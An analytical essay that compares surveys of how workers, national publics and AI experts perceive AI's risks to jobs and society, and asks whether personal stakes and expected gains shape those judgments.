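Separating worries about one's own job from worries about jobs in general therefore only partly resolves the disagreement between the surveys. When asked about their own jobs, people who don't use AI are more worried than users in EIG's survey, but less worried than users in the survey by Hartley and colleagues.

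Some of the remaining conflict may come from how the surveys define a user. About 28% of EIG's sample use AI only outside work. EIG counts them as users, but Hartley and colleagues would count them as non-users. If these people feel very safe, they make users look less worried in EIG's survey and non-users look less worried in Hartley and colleagues' survey. But for people who use AI at work to be the more worried group in EIG's data too, no more than about one in ten of those who use it only outside work could see a threat to their career, compared with 36% of people who never use it.

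The wording probably matters more. EIG had people choose whether AI was a threat to their career, an opportunity, or neither on balance. A programmer who sees a 25% chance of losing her job and a 75% chance of a better one could reasonably choose "opportunity", while telling Hartley and colleagues "25%". A shop assistant who sees a 10% chance of losing his job and nothing to gain might choose "threat". She thinks she is more likely to lose her job than he does, but he gives EIG the more negative answer because he expects no benefit to offset the loss. On this reading, the surveys don't conflict, because people who use AI see a greater chance of losing their job and also more to gain.

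Jacobs found something similar in Denmark and especially India, where people who actively used AI at work saw more threat to their own jobs but less threat to society. The Indian sample was online and 77% of it were graduates, so it can't show what American workers think, but it does show the two attitudes can coexist.

It's also unclear how much of EIG's gap comes from using AI. EIG suggests that use may reduce worry, as exposure therapy does, by making AI's limits more obvious. But people who dislike AI are also less likely to try it, and the survey can't separate the two effects. General pessimism also predicted worry about AI. Workers who thought that good jobs were hard to find, that America no longer values hard work, or that their own career was disappointing were more likely to see AI as a threat. These beliefs explained slightly more of the variation in worry than AI use did, and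 far more than income, age, sex and other characteristics combined.

### Using AI without gaining from it

The Boston Fed's survey helps explain why AI use is sometimes associated with more fear and sometimes with less. Its researchers asked people who had encountered AI whether they had felt more productive at work since it was introduced. They then estimated how likely people who gave each answer were to worry about losing their job to AI, controlling for income, industry, age, education and other traits.

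| "I feel more productive at work" | Share of sample | Worried about job loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly disagree | 47% | 6.4% |
| Neutral | 21% | 21.2% |
| Strongly agree | 6% | 6.1% |

Most people in the first group had not handed any tasks to AI, and their work may be hard to combine with it. Those who strongly agreed had handed over the most tasks and had benefited from doing so. The neutral workers had handed over some tasks without becoming clearly more productive, and they were the most likely to say that their employer had new and unmanageable expectations of them (19%, compared with 9% of those who strongly agreed).

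This is roughly what we would expect if personal stakes shape perceived risk. Workers who gain the most from AI are not very worried, while those who give up tasks and get little in return worry the most. Workers barely affected by AI also gain nothing, but like many Americans over 65, they have no particular reason to expect a loss, and they worry as little as the workers who gain the most.

People counted as worried only if they chose one of the top two points on the scale for job loss, so a habit of choosing the middle option can't have produced this pattern. But the big winners are only 6% of a sample of at most 1,300, or fewer than 80 people, so about five worried workers would be enough to produce the 6.1%. The causation could also run the other way, since people who feel secure at work may be more willing to say that a new tool has made them more productive.

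The overall share of workers worried about losing their own job rose from 5% in December 2024 to just over 10% in December 2025, with increases in nearly all industries, age groups and levels of education. Exposure scores based on job tasks hardly change from one year to the next, so they can't explain this rise. Better AI, more use of it and a year of alarming headlines are all possible explanations.

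### Programmers

Programmers use AI more than almost any other profession, and most of them like it. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses through its question-and-answer website for programmers, mostly from people who write software. Eighty percent used AI for at least an hour a day. Of those who gave their opinion of using AI tools in their work, 62% were favourable and 22% unfavourable. Among daily users, 71% were positive, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

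The question was about the tools, so the answers don't show that programmers feel safe in their jobs. A programmer can enjoy working with an AI agent and still expect her employer to need fewer programmers. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, developers who used AI put their chance of losing their job to it at about one in four. Among Stack Overflow's respondents, 22% said they were happy at work and 33% said they were not, though the survey doesn't show how much AI contributes to their unhappiness.

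European IT workers also seem to think that their skills will keep some value. Salivio (2026), in *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills*, reports on 15,729 survey responses collected by the recruitment site DevITJobs. Ninety-four percent said their workplace already uses AI tools, and 82% still thought it worthwhile to learn to code. DevITJobs has an interest in that answer because it advertises coding jobs, and junior developers already face a harder job market. Senior developers might recommend learning to code because it worked for them, even if the entry-level jobs they started in are disappearing.

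The evidence is mixed on whether technical workers are more afraid of AI. Ton (2025) studied posts from 2009 to 2024 on 72 Reddit forums for particular professions, from actuaries to firefighters. People in professions that rely on mathematics and problem-solving showed less concern about AI taking their jobs. Hartley and colleagues found that users with more fear were more likely to use AI for mathematics and programming. Both results could be right if people in technical professions feel safer overall, but those who hand the most work to AI feel less safe. Alternatively, attitudes may have changed since 2024, as AI became much better at mathematics and programming.

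### Have the layoffs come?

Hartley and colleagues also checked whether the feared job losses had happened. They compared occupations with different exposure scores before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If AI was destroying jobs, vacancies should have fallen more and unemployment should have risen more in the more exposed occupations.

Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of AI exposure on vacancies or unemployment. They converted exposure into the predicted share of workers who will use AI. For every ten-point increase in that share, vacancies fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations (the margin of error runs from a fall of about 8% to a small rise), and the share of workers becoming unemployed each month rose by 0.14 percentage points (from slightly below zero to 0.37). They conclude that workers' fears "are not borne out".

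That is too strong, because the workers were forecasting job loss over a period that has not ended. The survey first asked about job loss in early 2025, so even the earliest forecasts run into 2027, and those from March 2026 run to 2028. The vacancy data stop in February 2025, before anyone had answered the question, and the unemployment data stop in late 2025.

The unemployment test is also less precise than it looks. An extra 0.37 points a month adds up to between 8 and 9 points over two years, while workers in exposed occupations expected only 5 points more risk than other workers did over the same period. If the two groups differ by about ten points in predicted use, which is plausible, the test could not have ruled out a 5-point difference. It is evidence against mass layoffs in exposed occupations by 2025, but it would miss losses that hit all occupations equally, because it only compares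 occupations with each other.

One version of the analysis did find an effect. When Hartley and colleagues used exposure scores from the AI company Anthropic, vacancies fell by a statistically significant 11% for every ten points of predicted use. They distrust this result because Anthropic's scores depend largely on which tasks people use its Claude models for, and firms that are already cutting costs may be the quickest to adopt AI. This is a reasonable worry, but AI may still have contributed to the fall.

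Evidence from elsewhere is equally hard to interpret. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) estimates that British job postings in the second quarter of 2025 were 5.5% lower than they would have been if hiring had followed its earlier pattern. But *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that the risk of unemployment in exposed US occupations began to rise before ChatGPT existed, so something else was already increasing that risk. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* warns that most studies linking exposure to employment cannot separate the effects of AI from those of other changes in the economy.

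Hartley and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether workers are correctly predicting job losses or misreading their own experience with AI. Researchers could find out by surveying the same people again two years later. If the predictions are correct, workers who put their risk at 40% should have lost their jobs to AI about twice as often as those who said 20%.

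## Why are people in richer countries more worried about AI?

*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern about AI is especially widespread in high-income countries. The finding comes from a Pew survey of more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026, according to *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026). If people worried less about AI the more they stood to gain from it, we would expect less concern in rich countries, because people there use AI more than people in poor countries and most of the profits go to companies based there.

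Pew asked people how AI would affect the number of jobs in their country over the next 20 years. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that, across the 37 countries, a median of 46% expected fewer jobs, 9% expected more, 13% expected not much difference and 25% were not sure. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected AI to add jobs (27%) than to remove them (26%). In Thailand and the Philippines, "not sure" was more common than "fewer jobs".

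*Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a summary by the Russian news agency АПН, gives the results for the gloomier countries. Two of the figures for concern in the table come from Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a similar survey of 25 countries in spring 2025.

| Share of adults | Expect fewer jobs | Expect a wider gap between rich and poor | More concerned than excited |
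| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | 76% | 54% | 16% (2025) |
| Australia | 76% | 52% | 53% |
| United States | 71% | 46% | 52% |
| Greece | 68% | 42% | about half (2025) |
| Canada | 61% | 41% | 50% |

In every country, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it. Pakistanis were the most hopeful, with 24% expecting AI to narrow the gap.

National wealth predicts concern less reliably. Brazil is a middle-income country, but 52% of Brazilians were mainly concerned about AI, the same share as in the United States. АПН lists five countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned, and two of them, Israel and South Korea, are rich. TechSpot lists only Israel, so the difference in the other four may not be statistically significant.

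### Gallup's opposite result

Five days after Pew published its survey, Gallup published one covering 37 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern. In 34 of the 37 countries, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Any difference in the countries covered could hardly explain such a large reversal from Pew's results.

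The questions probably explain more of it. Pew asks people which feeling is stronger. Gallup considered doing the same, according to Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. Before its 2026 World Poll, which probably supplied the 37-country results, Gallup tested its questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. When asked whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried, many refused to choose. An Indian woman said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African man was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee, but also afraid that it would kill us. Gallup therefore switched to separate yes/no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry.

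The two kinds of question can give opposite results for the same people. Suppose that out of 100 people, 45 are both excited and worried, but more worried. Another 30 are only excited and 25 are only worried. If asked which feeling is stronger, 70 would say worry and 30 would say excitement. If asked about each feeling separately, 75 would report excitement and 70 would report worry.

The two surveys also differ in whose views they count. Gallup doesn't ask people who have never heard of AI about their attitudes to it. There are probably more of these people in poorer countries, since only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans told Pew in 2025 that they had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans. People who have heard of AI tend to be younger, better educated and more often online, and all three groups are more excited about it than others are. Leaving out everyone else therefore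 makes poorer countries look more enthusiastic than they are. Online surveys have the same problem, usually to a greater degree, because in poorer countries they mostly reach educated people in cities.

Pew tries to represent whole populations, but it doesn't interview them all in the same way. In 2025 it interviewed people by telephone in most of the rich countries and face to face in Israel and nine middle-income countries. People may be reluctant to sound gloomy in front of an interviewer, which could make middle-income countries look less worried than they are. Israel is the rich country where excitement is most common, which makes this explanation more plausible. But Brazilians also answered face to face and were among the most concerned, while South Koreans answered by telephone and were the least concerned.

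Roser found that in the United States, negative views of AI are more common than positive ones whichever question is asked. Worldwide, which view is more common can depend on the question. But both surveys found a lot of worry in rich Western countries. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

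### Expecting job losses and worrying about them

The ranking of countries changes when researchers ask how worried people are about job losses instead of whether they expect them. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) uses answers that the International Social Survey Programme collected from about 42,000 people in 29 countries between late 2022 and early 2026. The survey asked how worried people were that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs in the next ten years. On average, about 60% were very or somewhat worried. The share was highest in the Philippines, at 82%, and near the bottom in Finland, at 43%.

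Filipinos were the most worried about job losses in one survey, and among the least likely to predict them in another. The surveys took place at different times, which may explain the difference, but the answers are also compatible because a person's stake depends on how much a loss would hurt as well as how likely it is. A Filipino who doesn't know what AI will do to employment can tell Pew that he is not sure and still be very worried, especially if he has no savings and could expect little state help. A Finn who is confident that AI will eliminate jobs may worry less because losing her job would hurt her less.

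This may not be the whole reason Filipinos worry so much. They were also the most uncomfortable with driverless cars and with robots performing surgery, which have little to do with losing a job. Only three of the 29 countries (India, the Philippines and South Africa) are middle-income, so the survey can't show that people in poorer countries generally worry more about job losses. It does suggest that the pattern in Pew's survey partly reflects people in rich countries predicting job losses more confidently.

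### What country averages can hide

Even if rich countries do worry more, it doesn't follow that having more money makes a person more worried. To assume so would be an ecological fallacy, which means inferring how individuals differ from how the averages of groups or countries differ. Suppose there are two countries, and "better-off" means the same income in both:

| Invented example | Rich country | Poor country |
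| --- | --- | --- |
| Better-off people, share of population | 80% | 20% |
| Better-off people who are worried | 50% | 20% |
| Worse-off people who are worried | 70% | 40% |
| Everyone who is worried | 54% | 36% |

Worry is 18 points higher in the rich country, even though better-off people worry less in both countries. Something else about the rich country, perhaps its newspapers or its politics, raises worry by 30 points among both better-off and worse-off people. If the poor country grew until 80% of its people were better-off and nothing else changed, worry there would fall from 36% to 24%. Someone who looked only at the national averages would predict a rise to 54%, the rich country's level.

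Pew's 2025 survey found a similar pattern with education. Richer countries generally have better-educated populations and more concern about AI, but within countries, people with less education tend to be more concerned. Expectations about job losses don't reverse in this way. TechSpot reports that in many middle-income countries, wealthier and better-educated people are more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, as are people in richer countries. The ecological fallacy can therefore lead to a true conclusion, even though the reasoning is faulty.

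Most disagreement about AI is between people in the same country. Bautista and colleagues estimate that differences between countries account for only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes. The usual formula for estimates of this kind is

Share between countries = V ÷ (V + 3.29)

where V measures how far apart the countries are, and 3.29 is a fixed figure for the variation among people within a country. Both are on the scale of log-odds, a way of stretching percentages so that they don't stop at 0 and 100. A share of 6% means that V is about 0.21. If the average country has 60% of people worried, a country one standard deviation above it would then have about 70%, and a country one standard deviation below it would have about 49%.

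So countries can differ by 20 points even though nationality is a poor predictor of a person's views. Fully explaining the differences between countries would still leave more than nine-tenths of the variation in people's views unexplained. Those differences might account for a larger share if the survey included more poor countries.

Rich countries also have older populations, and older adults were more concerned about AI than younger ones in 18 of the 25 countries that Pew surveyed in 2025. The effect on national averages is probably small. If people over 50 were 15 points more likely to be concerned, and made up half of adults in a rich country and a quarter in a poor one, age would add about four points to the gap. But people aged 18 to 34 are more likely than older people to fear job losses in richer countries such as Canada, France and Sweden, and in poorer ones such as India, Indonesia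 and Malaysia, according to The News International. If this pattern is typical, younger populations should raise expectations of job losses in poorer countries, so age can't explain why people there expect fewer.

### Growth and office work

People in a growing economy may expect AI to help their country catch up. In a poor country, a chatbot might give medical advice to people who live far from a doctor, or let a small firm sell abroad without hiring a translator. Rich countries already have plenty of doctors and translators, so people there may focus more on the jobs at risk.

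If hope of growth explains the pattern, many people in poorer countries should expect AI to create jobs, not just be less likely to expect losses. In Nigeria 27% do, three times the median. But in Thailand and the Philippines, "not sure" was a more common answer than "fewer jobs", which is no sign of hope. It is also hard to see why Brazilians would be as concerned as Americans if people in middle-income countries generally expected AI to help them catch up.

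Another explanation is that rich countries have more office jobs, which tend to score higher for exposure to AI. This would also explain why better-educated people in middle-income countries expect more job losses, since they are more likely to work in offices. But TechSpot reports that much of that gap comes from greater uncertainty among people with lower incomes and less education, so they may not be any more confident that jobs are safe.

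Exposure doesn't easily explain differences among rich countries either. In August 2025, YouGov surveyed nine of them and found that people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were consistently more negative about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In the English-speaking countries, only 25 to 28% thought AI's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 42% of Danes and 49% of Spaniards. Yet Denmark is at least as rich as Britain and also has many office workers.

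Workers in the English-speaking countries were not consistently more worried about their current jobs, as we would expect if greater job exposure to AI explained their gloom. Those countries were spread fairly evenly through the ranking, and only 16 to 27% of workers in each of the nine countries were worried. But when YouGov asked about future careers, 33 to 36% of people in the English-speaking countries were worried, compared with 21 to 28% in the others. English speakers may expect AI to affect their work later, or they may just be applying a gloomy view of AI in general to a distant future. They also read many of the same news stories, which could spread such a view from one country to another.

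The divide may depend partly on which question people are asked. In the same year, Pew found that about half of Italians were mainly concerned about AI, similar to the shares in Australia and the United States. But in YouGov's survey, no more than 27% of Italians thought the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits. An Italian could feel more concern than excitement and still expect AI to do more good than harm.

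Researchers could test the effect of exposure more directly by comparing people who do the same job in different countries, such as teachers. If exposure explains the gap between rich and poor countries, that gap should be much smaller among teachers than among everyone else.

### Hearing more about AI

Moira Fagan, a researcher on Pew's 2026 survey, offers a different explanation. People in wealthier countries are more likely to have heard or read a lot about AI, and people who know more about it are more likely to expect it to eliminate jobs.

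Differences in how many people are unsure could produce a gap between countries even if people with an opinion were equally pessimistic everywhere. If six in ten of those with an opinion expect fewer jobs, 54% of the whole population will say "fewer jobs" in a country where 10% are not sure, but only 36% will in a country where 40% are not sure. Since a median of 25% were not sure in Pew's survey, this may account for a good part of the gap in expected job losses. It can't explain Nigeria, where people with an opinion are evenly split between more jobs and fewer.

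Awareness of AI explains concern less well. More than half of people in Japan, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and Singapore have heard a lot about AI. The share is lower in the United States (48%) and Canada (47%), yet Americans and Canadians are among the most concerned. Within countries, the groups that have heard the most about AI, such as young adults and people who are online almost constantly, also tend to be more excited about it.

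That comparison is between groups, so it doesn't prove that the individuals who have heard the most are the excited ones. But it suggests that people can learn enough about AI to expect job losses without coming to dislike it. Both what people hear about AI and how much they hear probably matter.

### Trusting the government

Trust in regulation matches attitudes toward AI in several countries where wealth doesn't. In 2025, 72% of Israelis trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. Israelis are unusually excited about AI for people in a rich country, while about half of Americans and Greeks were mainly concerned. Trust was highest in India (89%) and also high in Indonesia (74%). Among individuals, Pew Research Center found that people who were more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their country to regulate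 it.

Trusting the government to stop companies from releasing dangerous systems could make people think harm is less likely, whatever they expect to gain from AI. But people who like AI for other reasons may assume that their government can handle it. In many countries, trust also depended on whether people supported the governing parties. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and those who lean Republican trusted the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and those who lean Democratic.

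Pew's survey methods could also have exaggerated the pattern, because some people will criticise their government online but not to an interviewer in person. Pew surveyed people face to face in India, Indonesia and Israel, by telephone in Greece, and mostly through an online panel in the United States.

### South Korea and Australia

Expected losses do not easily explain why South Koreans are less concerned about AI than Australians. South Koreans are as likely as Australians to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (76% in both countries), and slightly more likely to expect it to widen the gap between rich and poor (54% against 52%). Yet 53% of Australians were mainly concerned about AI in 2026, compared with 16% of South Koreans in 2025. АПН reports that in 2026 more South Koreans were still mainly excited (21%) than mainly concerned.

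The percentages are large enough to support a conclusion about individuals, so this is not an ecological fallacy. If at most 21% of South Koreans were mainly concerned, at least 55% expected fewer jobs but were not mainly concerned. In Australia, that group can be no larger than 47%, the share who were not mainly concerned. So this combination of views was more common in South Korea than in Australia.

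Most South Koreans must have said that they were equally concerned and excited. They could be as concerned as Australians but more excited. Suppose a South Korean and an Australian both rate their concern at 8 out of 10, but the South Korean rates her excitement at 8 and the Australian rates his at 4. She would say she was equally concerned and excited, and he would say he was more concerned than excited. Their answers would differ only because she expects more good from AI.

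On this reading, South Koreans expect large benefits from AI but don't assume the losses will be small. The affect heuristic predicts that good feelings about AI make losses seem less likely, but 76% of South Koreans expect fewer jobs, so any such effect there must be weak.

South Koreans might prefer middle answers. Bautista and colleagues found people in South Korea and Japan more comfortable than most with driverless cars and robotic surgery, but this may not reflect a real difference in attitudes. Their charts show only the share who were uncomfortable, meaning those who answered between 0 and 3 on a scale up to 10. A habit of answering 5 would lower that share just as real enthusiasm would. The question about jobs is better evidence against such a habit, because three-quarters of South Koreans predicted losses even though they could have chosen a middle answer, "not much difference".

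Recent history may have made South Koreans more tolerant of disruption. The country went from poverty to wealth within a lifetime, largely through manufacturing, and its companies now make many of the memory chips that AI data centres need. People who have seen better jobs replace old ones could expect that to happen again. If so, older South Koreans, who lived through the fastest growth, should be calmer about AI than younger ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. Japan is a problem for this explanation, because the Japanese seem similarly comfortable with robots and driverless cars despite three decades of slow growth.

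No other country in the survey had a larger share of people than South Korea who thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor. So South Koreans' calm also doesn't seem to come from expecting everyone to share in the gains.

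## Do experts and AI developers judge risk by what they stand to gain?

AI experts expect to gain much more from AI than most people do, and they worry about it much less. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) compared answers from 1,013 experts and 5,410 US adults in the second half of 2024.

| | AI experts | US adults |
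| --- | --- | --- |
| Expect AI to benefit them more than it harms them | 76% | 24% |
| Expect AI to harm them more than it benefits them | 15% | 43% |
| Expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Expect a negative effect on the US over 20 years | 15% | 35% |
| Think AI is very or extremely likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |

Among people with an opinion on whether AI would do them more good or harm, 84% of experts and 36% of the public expected to benefit. These figures leave out the third of the public who were not sure, so their uncertainty doesn't explain the gap.

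The experts lived in the United States and had published or spoken at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024, from academic meetings to trade shows. Pew Research Center emailed 7,933 of them, and about one in eight answered. Two-thirds worked at a university, a fifth worked for a company and 40% were students, so the typical expert was a young researcher rather than an executive with shares in an AI company. Those who answered may also differ from those who didn't. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, ignored an invitation to a different survey of AI researchers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she speculates that people who reply tend to be more junior or keen to have their voices heard.

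About three-quarters of Pew's experts were men, and the men were far more likely than the women to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country (63% against 36%). With equal numbers of men and women, the expert figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still nearly three times the public's 17%. A more recent comparison, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), found less optimism in both groups, but 33% of practitioners were favourable about AI's long-term impact, compared with 10% of the public.

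Seventy percent of Pew's experts were very or extremely concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 66% of the public, and the two groups were equally concerned about biased decisions. They differed much more on job loss, which greatly concerned 56% of the public but only 25% of experts. Yet experts were more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%) and lawyers (38% against 23%). If experts worried less about job loss because they felt good about AI in general, they should also have worried less about inaccurate information and bias. Their answers look more like those of people who expect others to bear the losses, although they may also have expected new jobs to replace the old ones.

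### How much a risk counts

A personal stake could make experts see less risk, or make the same risk matter less to them. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) looked at both possibilities in *Misalignments in AI Perception*. They asked 119 academic AI researchers, mostly in Germany, to rate the same 71 statements about AI's future that 1,100 members of the German public had rated. A peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in 2026, but the answers date from early 2023, according to Petrova's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (2026).

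On the scale from −100% to +100%, experts rated risk at +19% on average, compared with the public's +35%. Experts rated usefulness at +15%, compared with the public's −5%, and overall value at −4%, compared with the public's −20%.

Brauner and colleagues then estimated how each group combined risk (R) and benefit (B) into overall value (V). The equations are approximately

Experts: V = −10 − 0.20 × R + 0.62 × B

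Public: V = −4 − 0.36 × R + 0.70 × B

(The earlier equation for the German public had different weights because it compared statements. These compare people, using each person's average ratings.)

If two experts see equal benefit in AI but one rates its risk ten points higher, that expert's overall rating will typically be two points lower. Between two members of the public, the same difference in risk would lower the overall rating by 3.6 points. The weight on risk divided by the weight on benefit is 0.31 for experts and 0.51 for the public, which Brauner and colleagues describe as a third and a half. An expert therefore needs about three extra points of benefit to make up for ten extra points of risk, while a member of the public needs about five.

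This ratio resembles b, the risk attitude in Fox-Glassman and Weber's formula, so it relates more to risk acceptance than to perceived risk. With only 119 experts, it is also imprecise, and the published correlations suggest the true ratio could be anywhere from about an eighth to a half.

Experts are more favourable towards AI because they see less risk and, above all, more benefit, not because they weigh the two differently. Putting their average risk and benefit ratings into the public's equation gives an overall value of about 0, slightly higher than the −4% that experts actually gave. With the public's weights, the experts' higher benefit ratings raise the overall value by about 14 points, and their lower risk ratings raise it by about 6.

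Experts who saw more benefit from AI tended to see less risk, as they would if expecting benefits made them see less risk. But the correlation was weaker than among the public (−0.30 compared with −0.64). Experts may judge risk and benefit more separately because they know more about particular uses of AI, or they may have answered the survey less mechanically.

Experts saw far less risk than the public did in self-driving cars (−11% for experts, +36% for the public), but more in AI that "prefers certain groups of people" (+62% against +38%). This pattern is more consistent with specialist knowledge than with a general liking for AI.

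The ratings for "destroys many jobs" suggest a personal stake more strongly. Experts thought this more likely than the public did (+57% against +46%) and about as risky (+46% against +49%), but they rated its overall value as roughly neutral (+3%), while the public rated it negative (−34%). Experts also saw less risk in "threatens my professional future" (−13% against +15%). They seem to have accepted a danger they recognised but did not expect to face themselves. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so differences of less than about 25 points could easily be due to chance. The gap in overall value is larger, but it could also come from a belief that growth justifies job losses, whoever loses their job.

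### Knowledge, enthusiasm or status

Experts could worry less because of what they know rather than what they gain. Someone who has tested a self-driving car's brakes may have good reason to trust it. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that, among 111 AI experts surveyed, those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Field concludes that better communication about AI safety should start with such concepts. Lack of concern could also explain the unfamiliarity, since a researcher who thinks the danger is fanciful has little reason to read about it.

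Another possibility is that people who already like AI are more likely to make a career of it. If so, experts would be optimistic when they enter the field and would not become much more so as they learn and earn more. Pew's figures fit this, since 57% of experts under 30 and 54% of those aged 45 and over expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. But this is weak evidence, because the older experts chose the field when it was less fashionable and less lucrative. Surveying students before they choose a subject and following them into their careers would provide better evidence.

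Income and status might also affect how experts judge AI's risks, as they might in the white male effect. Researchers could check this by comparing AI experts with equally well-paid doctors or engineers who have nothing to do with AI.

Pew's figures for men and women already suggest that expected gain is not enough to explain experts' optimism:

| | Male experts | Men in the public | Female experts | Women in the public |
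| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expect AI to benefit them | 81% | 31% | 64% | 18% |
| Expect a positive effect on the US | 63% | 22% | 36% | 12% |

Male experts are 50 points more likely than other men to expect AI to benefit them personally, and female experts are 46 points more likely than other women. But when asked about AI's effect on the country, male experts are 41 points more likely than other men to expect a positive one, while the gap among women is only 24 points. Something besides expected gain must account for much of the difference between those two gaps. One possible explanation is that female experts feel excluded, since 64% of them thought that the people who design AI don't take women's views into account well, compared with 31% of male experts.

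### Companies and universities

Researchers at companies and universities often have similar training, so comparing their views of AI risk might show whether money affects their judgment. Pew's survey allows a rough comparison.

| AI experts working at | A company | A university |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expect AI to benefit them | 80% | 75% |
| Expect a positive effect on the US | 63% | 55% |
| Expect a negative effect on the US | 10% | 17% |
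| More excited than concerned | 54% | 45% |
| Have little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 39% | 60% |

Company experts are more optimistic about the country's future, but the 8-point gap is much smaller than the 39-point gap between experts and the public. The 8-point gap is also barely statistically significant, because the sample included only about 210 company experts.

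Comparing university and company experts is still a poor test of whether stakes affect how people judge risk, because the two groups' stakes hardly differ. University researchers expect to benefit from AI almost as much as company experts do, perhaps because it brings them grants, students and the prospect of a job at a company. The company group could also include people who work at banks, not just at AI developers. The two groups differ most on whether companies will behave responsibly, the question that bears most directly on company experts' interests. But company experts may also know more about the precautions their employers take.

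Other surveys that separate industry from universities find small differences or none:

- Field asked whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), industry staff averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27. Fewer than 20 industry staff took part, so the difference could be chance.
- O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 25% of those in industry thought AI companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the UK public. Academics were closer to the public and even more likely to want companies to get creators' permission.
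- Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which describes a panel of experts who make regular forecasts about AI, found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. But the leaders of the top AI companies expected more progress than the median expert did.

The last two do not measure perceived risk. A view about training data is a view about policy, and someone who expects fast progress may find the prospect exciting or frightening. The one relevant result from the survey of 4,000 researchers is that they saw more benefit in AI than the public did but had similar views of the risks.

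In Field's survey, AI safety researchers stood out far more than industry staff did. They strongly disagreed that people overstate AI's risks, averaging 1.57 on that question. Their stake is the opposite of industry's, since their grants and jobs depend on other people taking the danger seriously, so the result fits the idea that stakes shape perceived risk. It fits the other explanations just as well, because safety researchers know the most about the arguments for concern and probably chose the work because they were already worried. The survey also included fewer than a dozen of them, most recruited through a single fellowship programme.

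A better test would follow people as they move from universities to AI companies. If they were more optimistic before they moved, the explanation is self-selection. If they became more optimistic afterwards, the cause could be the money or what they learned on the job. Comparing colleagues who do the same work but own different numbers of shares would help to tell those two causes apart.

When experts disagree in public about AI's risks, they mostly argue about how large the danger is rather than whether it is worth accepting. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025, *Why They Disagree*) used language models to analyse arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and what causes what. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable,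 but they disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. So if stakes affect this debate, it is probably by changing what people believe about the danger. The study covered only the reasons guests gave, which may not be their motives.

### Insiders who warn

Some people who stand to gain from AI say it could kill everyone. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* credited the resignation with bringing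 AI risk to public attention.

Hubinger's estimate shows that a person with a large stake in AI can still see a large danger in it. It doesn't show that this is common, because employees who see little danger have less reason to say so publicly, and journalists have less reason to report it when they do. In the survey of 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI.

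On one reading, warnings like Hubinger's are likely to be sincere because they go against the speaker's interests. A company's staff usually do better when the company does, and saying publicly that its product might cause human extinction could frighten off customers and invite strict regulation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, and that lawmakers and investors were among those asking why companies were racing to build such a technology. But even someone who risks his salary to give a sincere warning can be badly wrong about the danger.

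The other reading is that the warnings serve the company. Saying that a technology could end the world implies that it is powerful, which may appeal to investors, and fear might lead to regulations that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Anthropic may have an extra reason to welcome such warnings, because it has long presented itself as the AI company most concerned with safety, as Fortune (2026) notes.

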